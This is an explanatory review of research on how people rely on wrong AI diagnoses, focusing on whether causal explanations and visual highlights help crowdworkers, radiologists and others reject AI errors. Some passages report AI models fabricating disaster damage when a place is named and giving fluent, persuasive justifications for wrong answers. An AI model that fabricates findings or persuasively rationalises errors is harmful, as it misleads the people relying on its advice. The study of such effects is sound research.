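# How Causal Explanations and Visual Highlights Affect Human Reliance on Wrong AI Diagnoses

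## Wrong AI diagnoses, explanations and the measurement of reliance

In AI-assisted diagnosis, a computer model examines a case, often an image, and gives a verdict, but a person makes the final decision. Radiologists read mammograms this way, factory inspectors check parts, and relief workers grade damage on satellite images. People often accept the model's mistakes, which researchers call over-reliance. The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is called under-reliance. Many systems explain the verdict in words or with marks on the image. These explanations are meant to produce appropriate reliance, in which people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they do.

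In *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers choose between their own correct judgement and an AI's wrong one. A worker might compare satellite images of a neighbourhood from before and after a disaster and correctly judge that one building had minor damage, while the AI labelled it "destroyed", marked a spot on the image and gave a reason in a sentence or two. One participant gave up the right answer as soon as the label appeared, before seeing any mark or reason, and noted, "I looked even harder for a destroyed building."

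### How a diagnosis can be wrong

The AI's output in this example has two parts that can be wrong separately. The AI assessment is the damage level, and the localisation is the place in the image where the AI marks the problem. If a building has minor damage, "destroyed" is a wrong assessment even if the mark is on the correct roof. The AI can also correctly output "minor damage" for an image but mark an intact house two streets away, which is a misplaced highlight. Scoring only the damage level would count that output as correct, even though a repair crew sent to the marked house would find no damage. In factory inspection, a highlight is misplaced if it surrounds sound material while the scratch is elsewhere on the part.

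An assessment of whether a problem exists can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a failure to detect a problem that exists, and a false alarm is a report of one that doesn't. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) documents false alarms in which models reported damage in satellite images taken before the disaster.

A false alarm usually gives the person a spot to inspect, but a miss marks nothing on the image and gives them no reason to look again. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study of misses in breast screening. The radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared the case. They also looked at those cases for less time.

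### What counts as an explanation

People explain their judgments about building damage in several ways, and AI systems could in principle offer any of these explanations. Shin, Holstein and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human Explanation Strategies to Inform the Design of Explainable AI*, asked 60 crowdworkers to judge ten pairs of satellite images each and explain every answer. Some gave a causal explanation, arguing that an event or mechanism produced the damage. "The building has roof damage. Probably a hurricane came and hit it," one wrote. People can also infer damage from its cause, for example by seeing floodwater in the street and concluding that a house is damaged even though no damage is visible.

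Workers far more often compared the images from before and after the disaster. They pointed to changes in a particular building more than 200 times, though the website encouraged this by showing the two images side by side. Others cited the extent of the damage ("Approximately a half of the building was collapsed") or the number of damaged structures in the whole scene. A few explained why they were unsure, for instance because a shadow covered the building.

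All of these are text explanations, meaning written reasons for an assessment. A visual highlight is any mark on an image or text that shows what the AI treats as relevant, such as a box, a pin or a coloured word. A saliency map is a type of visual highlight, a heatmap that software computes from the model to show which parts of the image influenced its output. Some systems show similar past cases with their known answers and leave the person to judge how well the comparison fits.

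A causal explanation in this sense is about the building and the flood, and does not describe what happened inside the model. A saliency map shows which parts of the image influenced the model's output. If it highlights a flooded road next to a house, the road's pixels influenced the output, but the map does not show whether the flood damaged the house. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites research in which people inferred more from saliency maps than the maps support.

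In the satellite experiment, other crowdworkers wrote the explanations, and the researchers presented them as the AI's. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to reasons about the world when they believe a machine produced them. It cannot show whether an existing model would produce reasons of that quality.

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, in *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give examples from bird identification. In one, the AI correctly identifies a cerulean warbler but wrongly describes it as having a white belly and a grey head. In another, it misidentifies a yellow bird as an American goldfinch but describes the bird accurately. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, in *Imperfections of XAI*, criticize research on explainable AI for studying wrong advice but neglecting wrong explanations.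 This matters to anyone who hopes people will use explanations to test advice. Someone who rejects all advice that comes with a wrong explanation will reject some correct advice, and an accurate explanation can lead even a careful reader to accept wrong advice.

### Answers before and after advice

To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, a researcher needs to know what the person thought beforehand. Participants therefore usually answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) based the most widely used set of measures on this procedure. They keep only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, because if a doctor and an AI both answer "pneumonia" and the doctor stays with it, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. Excluding cases of agreement leaves four possible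 outcomes.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise them, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Relative AI reliance** = switches to right advice ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right
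- **Relative self-reliance** = own right answers kept ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Suppose a person judges whether each of 100 buildings has damage. The person's first answer is right on 60 buildings and the AI's answer is right on 70. Both are right on 45 and both are wrong on 15. The AI could therefore correct the person on 25 buildings and mislead them on 15. If the person switches to the AI's answer on 15 of the 25, relative AI reliance is 15/25 = 0.6. If the person keeps their first answer on 9 of the 15, relative self-reliance is 9/15 = 0.6. If the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with, the final score is 45 + 15 + 9 = 69.

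If an added explanation makes the AI more persuasive whether or not it is right, the person might switch on 20 of the 25 and keep their own answer on only 6 of the 15. Relative AI reliance would rise to 0.8, relative self-reliance would drop to 0.4, and the score would rise to 71. A study that reported only accuracy would show an improvement, even though the person now catches fewer of the AI's mistakes.

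Real explanations have produced a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar cases raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on the case's features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the loss of self-reliance runs from 1.0% to 24.6%.

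However, highlights can make people more likely to accept correct advice without making them much more likely to accept wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews they saw. For about half of the participants, the system coloured the words that had influenced its verdict. When participants started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer 39% of the time with colouring and 30% without it (relative AI reliance). When they started with the correct answer and the AI was wrong, the rate at which they kept their answer hardly differed, at 69% with colouring and 72% without it (relative self-reliance). Participants in both groups usually kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, which shows that people do not always defer to machines.

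A deeper objection to treating high ratios as the goal is that people can perform well with a low one. In the example, someone who simply copied the AI would score 70 with a relative self-reliance of zero, while the person who weighed every case scored 69. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. It proposes separating how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell cases apart. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad does well to always follow the AI or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for errors without a detectable pattern. On this view, an explanation is useful when it helps people tell good advice from bad, and the ratios alone do not show whether it does.

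Definitions of over-reliance also vary between studies. An older one counts every final answer that matches wrong advice, even when the person had already made the same mistake alone. In the first version of the example, that gives 21 acceptances out of 30 wrong verdicts, or 70%. The definition from Schemmer and colleagues gives 6 out of 15, or 40%. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older definition, ten used the one from Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third. Comparing percentages across papers without checking the denominators is therefore risky.

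The two ratios also exclude cases in which the participant and the AI give different wrong answers, which can happen when there are more than two options. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) applied the ratios to a task in which people chose between the common cold, influenza and dengue fever. If the patient has a cold but the participant answers "influenza" and the AI outputs "dengue", neither ratio counts the case, even if the participant then switches to dengue, the more alarming diagnosis. The same can happen with the four damage levels in the satellite task.

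Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may itself reduce over-reliance. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, and Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improved reliance. Workers who see the AI's answer immediately may therefore accept more of its mistakes than participants in two-step experiments do.

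### The pull of a wrong label

A wrong AI diagnosis can mislead people even without an explanation, so the results of experiments on explanations have to be compared with that baseline. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and graded them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for every case. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

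| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly, right suggestion | Graded correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists graded mammograms with almost the same accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger.

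These effects are large, but the study's design probably helped produce them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the first ten cases served to establish the system's credibility and that no real AI produced the suggestions. It warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The study also compared cases with right suggestions to cases with wrong ones, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have graded the same images unaided.

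*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that includes the missing comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which raised false alarms on some of them. Inexperienced readers rated the false-alarm cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they could see the AI's marks. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. Expertise therefore protected readers completely in this study, but only partly in the mammography test. Nine readers are too few to establish which result is typical.

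### Who decides that the AI was wrong

Every rate of over-reliance depends on a reference standard, the answers researchers use to score the AI and the person. For mammograms or satellite images, those answers come from other people's judgement. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of standard matters. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. In the AI condition, the students answered first, then saw the AI's verdict, its confidence and a heatmap, and answered again. The AI was wrong on 15 of the 50 X-rays, according to the labels in the public repository they came from.

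The researchers then had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images independently. This panel graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful, between healthy and diseased, and the main analysis left those images out. Although the students had done nothing differently, over-reliance as a share of all answers given with AI was 15.6% under the repository labels and 7.8% under the panel's.

Two changes produced the fall. Dropping the 23 doubtful images, while keeping the repository's labels for the rest, lowered the over-reliance rate from 15.6% to 11.4%. Switching to the panel's labels for the remaining 27 then lowered it to 7.8%. This second drop came from five X-rays that the repository listed as healthy and the panel judged to be diseased. The AI had detected disease in three of them, so 101 answers changed from over-reliance to justified agreement. It had found nothing in the other two,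 so 51 answers changed from justified agreement to over-reliance.

The percentages look low partly because their denominator includes all the cases in which the AI was right. They rise to roughly 52%, 44% and 35% when calculated only over answers given after wrong advice. Baltay and colleagues also count agreement with a wrong verdict as over-reliance even if the student had already made the same mistake. About 400 answers qualify as over-reliance under the repository labels, but only 59 answers changed from right to wrong after the AI's output appeared, so at most 59 would count under the stricter definition of Schemmer and colleagues.

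The true figure may not be 7.8% either. The panel's members often disagreed before they conferred. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.18 for the exact grade and 0.38 for whether the image was healthy or diseased. The figure also depends on the choice to leave out the doubtful images. If those images count as healthy, over-reliance comes to 354 of 2,550 answers, or 13.9%, and in most of these the students accepted a false alarm. If they count as diseased, it comes to 533 answers, or 20.9%, and in all of these the students accepted the AI's failure to detect disease. Baltay and colleagues therefore do not treat the direction of the errors as a finding about the students.

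## The case that causal explanations help people reject a wrong diagnosis

A causal explanation gives people something to check besides the diagnosis itself. If an AI outputs only "major damage", a relief worker can only look at the house again. If it adds that a flood damaged the house, the worker can also look for water, and a dry street counts against the diagnosis. The main evidence that people use causal explanations this way is the satellite experiment by Morrison and colleagues. The researchers collected the explanations in Study 1, then presented them as an AI's in Study 2 and tracked how other people's answers changed.

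Causal explanations brought more people back to the right damage level than other explanations did when the AI's level was wrong. But they also led more people away from the damaged building when the AI had the level right but marked the wrong place. Both findings are based on a small number of people and images.

### Four ways to explain damage

Shin and colleagues first reported Study 1 in 2021. Its crowdworkers practised on 27 pairs of satellite images before judging the ten test pairs, which showed the effects of hurricanes, floods, wildfires and an earthquake. They marked the images with boxes, pins, circles or lines, wrote a note on each mark and added an overall explanation. Shin and colleagues asked them to convince other participants that their judgement was correct. The right answers came from xBD, a public collection of satellite images that disaster experts and image analysts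 had labelled.

Two researchers sorted the explanations into six strategies. Two of these, pointing to the affected part of a building and giving reasons for doubt, were too rare to use in Study 2.

| Strategy | What the worker argued from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal story | An event or mechanism that produced the damage | "From the evidence of flooding, the structure seems to have been affected" |
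| Before-and-after contrast | A change between the two images | "The structure is no longer there" |
| Extent of damage | How much of the building the disaster damaged | "it has lost the majority of its roof" |
| Number of damaged structures | How much of the whole scene the disaster damaged | "There are some structures remaining but most have been very damaged" |

Workers can use different strategies to explain the same evidence. One saw the bare outline of a building and used a contrast, writing that the building was no longer there. Another gave a causal explanation in several steps, arguing that a wildfire had destroyed a building and left only its outline.

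The strategies were sometimes hard to tell apart, especially causal stories. One researcher applied the causal labels 88 times and the other 57 times, while they labeled before-and-after contrasts 510 and 519 times. For Study 2, the team chose explanations that used only one strategy.

### One trial in five stages

Study 2 had 60 new participants in four groups of 15. Each person judged four image pairs, and the supposed AI's output was different in each:

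- right assessment, right location
- right assessment, partly right location
- right assessment, wrong location
- wrong assessment

A person's four pairs each came with a different explanation strategy. Across the four groups, every strategy appeared once with every kind of output.

One group, for example, saw a causal explanation of a wrong assessment. The images showed the site of a wildfire near Santa Rosa, California, where a building had burnt to the ground. The right answer was therefore "destroyed", and the AI's wrong answer must have understated the damage. The trial ran as follows:

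1. The participant sees the images from before and after the fire, chooses one of four damage levels (none, minor, major or destroyed) and drops a pin on the damage.
2. The AI's damage level appears.
3. The AI's marks on the image appear. In this trial they are on the right building.
4. A short text appears with each mark.
5. An overall explanation of the damage level appears.

The participant gives a damage level and a pin location at every stage, so one trial yields five answers. They also rate their confidence each time and, from the second stage on, how helpful the new information was. Comments are optional.

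This procedure shows which piece of information changed people's answers. In their main analysis, Morrison and colleagues compared the second stage with the fifth to measure what the marks and texts added after people had seen the AI's verdict.

### When the assessment was wrong

The number of people who chose the right damage level differed among the four strategies (p = 0.001). A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the strategies all worked equally well, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Follow-up tests compared the causal explanation with each of the other strategies, correcting for the number of comparisons.

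| Causal explanation compared with | p, right damage level (AI's level wrong) | p, right location (AI's location wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after contrast | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| Extent of damage | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| Number of damaged structures | 0.001 | 0.275 |

The results in the middle column support causal explanations, and those in the last column count against them. The other three strategies did not differ significantly from one another in either situation.

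With the causal explanation, the number of right answers rose steeply at the fourth stage, when the texts appeared. The AI's marks had been visible since the third stage, so the text probably caused most of the increase. One participant started with the right level, switched to the AI's, and switched back after reading the text. This person disagreed with the AI's reasoning and wrote that "it convinced me that my initial assessment was correct."

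The result was slightly weaker for agreement with the AI's wrong level. Agreement dropped sharply when people saw the causal explanation but rose when they saw the number of damaged structures (p = 0.002 for the difference). The causal explanation also differed significantly from the before-and-after contrast (p = 0.041), but not from the extent of damage (p = 0.140). The two measures can differ because there are four damage levels, so someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

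Morrison and colleagues explain the result by noting that people readily reason about causes, even in statistical problems where causal reasoning doesn't apply. This may make a fault in a causal story easier to notice than one in a comparison or a count. When the AI's assessment was right, they found no significant difference in how the explanation strategies changed people's assessments. They therefore suggest that causal explanations may be most valuable where an AI is likely to make mistakes.

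However, the advantage might come mostly from how easy the explanation was to check, rather than from its causal content. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies and found that explanations reduced over-reliance more when they made the AI's mistake more obvious. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If so, a causal explanation about something invisible from above, such as a weakened foundation, would help little, while a count of collapsed roofs could help a lot. The satellite experiment cannot distinguish between these accounts, because its causal text accompanied a building that had visibly burnt down, so the text was also easy to check.

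### When only the location was wrong

When the AI gave the right level but marked the wrong place, people who saw the causal explanation lost the right location more often than those who saw the before-and-after contrast or the extent of damage.

This drop came at the third stage, when participants could see the marks but had read no explanation, so the text of the causal explanation cannot have caused it. Several people moved their pins at this point, and the group's confidence rose strongly. The difference was still there at the fifth stage, so the later texts didn't undo the drop. Still, four of the 15 people in the causal group commented that the AI had not marked a meaningful region, the same number as with the before-and-after contrast and the extent of damage.

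Morrison and colleagues suggest that people who explain damage causally tend to mark possible causes, and that other people then mistake the marked cause for the damage. For example, a worker in Study 1 might have circled a flooded road to argue that the house beside it was damaged. The circle makes sense as part of that argument, but it becomes a misplaced highlight when it is shown as the place where the AI located the damage.

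This explanation is plausible because workers in Study 1 were asked to mark evidence for the damage level and were not told to mark the damaged building. Some of the "wrong" locations may therefore have been good evidence that Study 2 presented as something else. Using one colour for the damaged building and another for the suspected cause of the damage might avoid the confusion, but the experiment did not test this.

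One of the study's measures fits this explanation less well. If people mistook the marked cause for the damage, those in the causal group should have moved their pins to the AI's mark more often than the others did. But agreement with the AI's location did not differ significantly between strategies (p = 0.836). People in the causal group moved their pins off the right building more often, but there is no clear evidence that they moved them to the AI's mark more often. A misplaced mark can also make people less accurate just by drawing their attention away from the damage. Morrison and colleagues also suggest that people may learn to associate the wrong features with a damage level and carry this into later judgements, but they didn't test this.

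### How many people changed their answers

Each group had 15 people, so one person is 6.7 percentage points. Morrison and colleagues graph the changes without listing the numbers of people, but their p-values closely fit the following net changes between the second and fifth stages.

| Explanation | Right damage levels gained or lost (AI's level wrong) | Right locations gained or lost (AI's location wrong) |
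|---|---|---|
| Causal story | +5 | −5 |
| Before-and-after contrast | −1 | 0 |
| Extent of damage | 0 | 0 |
| Number of damaged structures | −2 | −2 |

These counts are reconstructed, but running the same tests on them gives p-values very close to the published ones. The case for causal explanations and the case against them each depend on about five people. In a group of 15, five people make a large difference of 33 percentage points, but a few different responses could change the result.

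If four people instead of five in the causal group had regained the right damage level, the advantage over the extent of damage would no longer be significant (p ≈ 0.11), but the other two comparisons would be. If four instead of five had lost the right location, neither comparison would remain significant (p ≈ 0.07). The finding about wrong assessments is therefore the more robust of the two.

The paper's appendix lists 32 overall tests, covering different outcomes, kinds of AI output and pairs of stages, so one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. A strict correction for the number of tests would lower the threshold to about 0.0016. The result for wrong assessments (0.001) would meet that threshold, unlike the result for wrong locations (0.01).

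### Different images for different explanations

The choice of images is a more serious problem than the number of people. Morrison and colleagues could only use explanations that workers in Study 1 had written, and they could not find all four strategies for the same image. In both situations that produced the main results, each strategy came with a different image, so the causal explanation of a wrong assessment was just one worker's explanation of one wildfire.

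That wildfire image was one of the two that workers in Study 1 had judged most accurately. The extent-of-damage explanation came with one of the two hardest images, a flood scene with many buildings. Nobody in Study 1 had correctly located the damaged building.

The marks also differed between trials. In the causal trial, the AI gave the wrong damage level but marked the right building. In the trial about the number of damaged structures, both the level and the mark were wrong, and a third of the participants ended up agreeing with the wrong mark. The mark in the extent-of-damage trial cannot have been fully right either, because it came from a worker in Study 1, and none of those workers had found the right place. The causal group therefore saw obvious destruction with a mark pointing to it. Some of them might have returned to the right answer after another look, regardless of the explanation.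 The experiment cannot rule this out because no group answered five times without explanations.

The location result has a similar weakness. The before-and-after explanation came with an image of the Mexico earthquake, the other scene in which nobody in Study 1 had located the damage. If hardly anyone in Study 2 had the right location at the second stage, hardly anyone could abandon it at the third. The comparison with the causal group would then mainly reflect the difficulty of the earthquake image. The comparison between the causal and extent-of-damage groups does not have this problem, but those groups also saw different images.

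Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the images, but respond that they compared changes between stages rather than final scores. This partly solves the problem. If 14 of 15 people judge an easy image correctly at both the start and the end, the change is zero, so their high final score is not counted as an effect of the explanation.

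But the size of a change can also depend on the image. Suppose 14 people start with the right answer on an easy image, six of them switch after seeing a wrong label, and five switch back after reading the explanation, for a gain of five. On a hard image, perhaps only four people start with the right answer and two switch after seeing the label. Then at most two can switch back, however good the explanation is. Subtracting the second stage from the fifth does not remove this difference.

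The appendix contains evidence that the images mattered in this way. It reports tests of whether the four strategies differed, measured both from the second stage and from people's own first answers.

| AI output and outcome | p, from the AI's verdict to the last explanation | p, from the first answer to the last explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assessment: right damage levels | 0.001 | 0.67 |
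| Right assessment, wrong location: right locations | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Everything right: right damage levels | 0.511 | 0.005 |

In the last row, the AI was right about everything. The groups differed when the count started from people's own answers, but not when it started after they saw the AI's verdict. So most of the difference must have arisen when people saw the verdict, before they had any explanation. If this wasn't chance, the most likely reason is that a right verdict helped more on some images than on others. If so, the images may also affect how strongly people respond to a wrong verdict and how easily they recover from it.

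The first row also limits the main finding. The second stage is the right baseline for measuring what an explanation adds to a verdict, but when accuracy is measured from people's unaided answers, the causal group's change did not differ significantly from the other groups'. The causal explanation seems to have reversed harm that the wrong verdict had just caused, but there is no good evidence that it made people better at judging damage than they had been alone.

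In the case where the AI's location was partly right, two strategies, the causal explanation and the extent of damage, used the same hurricane image. The four strategies did not differ significantly in that case, either in correct damage levels (p = 0.089) or in correct locations (p = 0.400). This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and the AI's assessment was right. Morrison and colleagues recommend a larger experiment with all four strategies on every image, which would settle most of these doubts.

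### Whether the result would carry over to real systems

The explanations in the wrong-assessment trials came from crowdworkers who had made a mistake and were trying to justify it. An AI model might justify its mistakes more convincingly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support in an experiment with abstract visual puzzles. People who read explanations written by a language model recovered from 16.2% of its wrong predictions, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 37.5% for people who saw a probability for the prediction. These explanations were not causal in the sense used here, but the result is a reason not to assume that errors in AI-written text will be as easy to spot as errors in a crowdworker's.

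Current models also make a kind of mistake that a causal explanation might make seem plausible. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* found that naming the place in the prompt led models to report damage where there was none. If a model reports damage because it has information about a hurricane there, it could give the hurricane as its explanation. The hurricane would be real and the explanation would make sense, so a reader would find the mistake only by checking the roof itself for damage.

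The participants in Study 2 were also crowdworkers with only brief practice, and Morrison and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to experts. An expert might notice a false causal explanation sooner, or might reject the wrong diagnosis without a causal explanation. Participants also answered once before they saw the AI's diagnosis and four times afterwards, which an analyst with hundreds of images to process may not have time to do.

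Written explanations in general also don't show the benefit that the causal one did. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no significant change in accuracy when AI-written explanations varied in persuasiveness, although neutral explanations led people to follow the AI more often than predictions alone did. If the satellite result is real, it must come from something specific to causal explanations or to that one explanation.

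### Replications and later citations

No direct replication of Study 2 seems to exist. In the closest follow-up, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) borrowed the idea of presenting human explanations as an AI's and applied it to reading comprehension. They asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and justify their answers, in writing or by highlighting words. Another 136 people then each judged whether eight supposed AI answers were correct. Four of the eight were wrong but came with explanations that supported them.

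Participants were right in 92 of 120 judgements with written human explanations, 87 of 120 with no explanation, and 81 of 120 with explanations by ChatGPT. None of the differences between the written conditions was significant (p = 0.33), and Pafla and colleagues note that their study was too small to detect small effects. The study also provides little evidence about causal explanations in particular. Most of the written explanations they collected copied or paraphrased the passage, which is a natural way to justify an answer that is already in the text. The few they tested clarified the passage or contrasted possible answers.

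Spitzer and colleagues, including members of the original team, later studied incorrect explanations but did not compare the four strategies again. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises two such experiments. Incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds, and also lowered performance in a task on architectural styles. The experiments do not show whether people recognise an incorrect explanation more easily when it is causal.

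Unrelated studies can also look like replications because they share the word "causal". In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), a causal explanation is a sentence that attributes the AI's label partly to the value of a feature, such as a person's age. It explains the AI's output rather than an event in the world.

Some later papers describe the satellite experiment as stronger than it was. Pafla and colleagues write that causal explanations can reduce over-reliance and improve accuracy, and mention the risk of incorrect rationalisations. Their summary is close to the original abstract but leaves out that the accuracy gain was relative to people who had just seen a wrong verdict.

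Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) go much further in *AI Knows Best?*, a paper about an AI that helps people judge how tutors praise students. In reviewing earlier research, they correctly report that causal explanations helped people recognise a wrong AI. But they also credit the same experiment with two findings that are not in Morrison and colleagues' 2023 paper: that misleading visual cues often persuade people more than errors in text, and that wrong visual and written explanations together can create a "double misdirection" effect. The nearest result to the first is the shift in pins when the marks appeared, but Morrison and colleagues did not compare misleading marks with misleading text. They also couldn't have measured a double misdirection effect, because the marks and text in each trial came from the same worker and the researchers never made one wrong while keeping the other right.

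Chen and colleagues also list the experiment among studies in which experts working with an AI outperformed both experts alone and the AI alone, but the experiment included no experts and did not compare people's performance with an AI's. They also cite it as evidence that highlights can reduce reliance on AI, although its clearest result about highlights was that people stopped identifying the right location when highlights appeared in the wrong place.

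## The case that explanations persuade whether or not the AI is right

The causal explanation in the satellite experiment may have helped because people tested it against the image. A more pessimistic view is that people seldom test explanations and instead take their presence as a sign that the AI is competent, much as a patient may trust a doctor who gives reasons over one who doesn't. A model can produce fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one, so on this view explanations generally raise agreement with both, and causal explanations are at best an exception.

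Some of the best evidence for this account of people's motives comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 308 American adults hard factual questions, along with answers from a supposed AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, and some came with links to sources. When there were no links, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided.

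Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. Explanations also made them less curious. They were likely to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 28% of those that came with one. In the exit questionnaire, 28 people wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when it came without an explanation, and one called such answers "too hard to trust".

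### Where the view comes from

By 2020, many experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, people with an AI reached 75%, and the AI alone reached 87%. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often, even an explanation with no useful content, would have raised their scores.

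Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that the AI and people did about equally well. Crowdworkers judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on the LSAT.

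About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation of that answer, or explanations of the AI's two most likely answers. In an adaptive version, the second explanation appeared only when the AI was unsure. The explanations were coloured words or phrases for reviews and arguments of one or two sentences for LSAT answers.

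No explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, for example, people scored 89% without explanations and 88% when the AI explained its answer. But on beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When participants were asked how they had used the AI, 138 mentioned its explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them to check its reasoning.

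On book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer made participants about 5 points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and the website told participants after every review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

In the LSAT study, the researchers wrote the arguments for wrong answers themselves and matched their tone and length to a textbook's explanations of right ones, so readers couldn't use style to spot the wrong arguments. Explanations that an AI generates for wrong answers may be clumsier, although those from current language models often aren't.

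### Four interfaces for judging used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows the same shift towards agreeing with the AI in a study that used a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Its 240 participants, from Germany and Austria, judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none was a dealer or appraiser. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and the model's advice. The advice was right on 12 of the 16, according to three independent automotive experts.

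The researchers ran the model three times on each car, once on the photographs, once on the specifications, and once on both together to produce the overall verdict. Sixty people used each of four interfaces, which showed different amounts of this output. The rates for the middle two interfaces are calculated from the shares of trials that the researchers report.

| What the person saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
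|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict and separate verdicts on photographs and specifications | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, each with an explanation | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Participants answered only once, after seeing the advice, so "accepted" includes answers they would have given anyway.

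The richest interface raised acceptance of right advice by 9.6 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 8.4 points, from 56.2% to 64.6%. The gap between the two rates barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8. If the interface had helped people tell right advice from wrong, they would have accepted less of the wrong advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* distinguishes between how much advice people accept and how well they choose which advice to accept. By a rough calculation using this distinction, about nine-tenths of the improvement in correct decisions from the plainest interface to the richest came from accepting more advice rather than choosing better. People with the plainest interface accepted 65% of all advice, and would have been right 57.4% of the time if they had chosen at random which advice to accept. People with the richest interface accepted 74%,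 and would have been right 62.1% of the time if they had chosen at random. Both groups' real scores were between 4 and 5 points above these figures.

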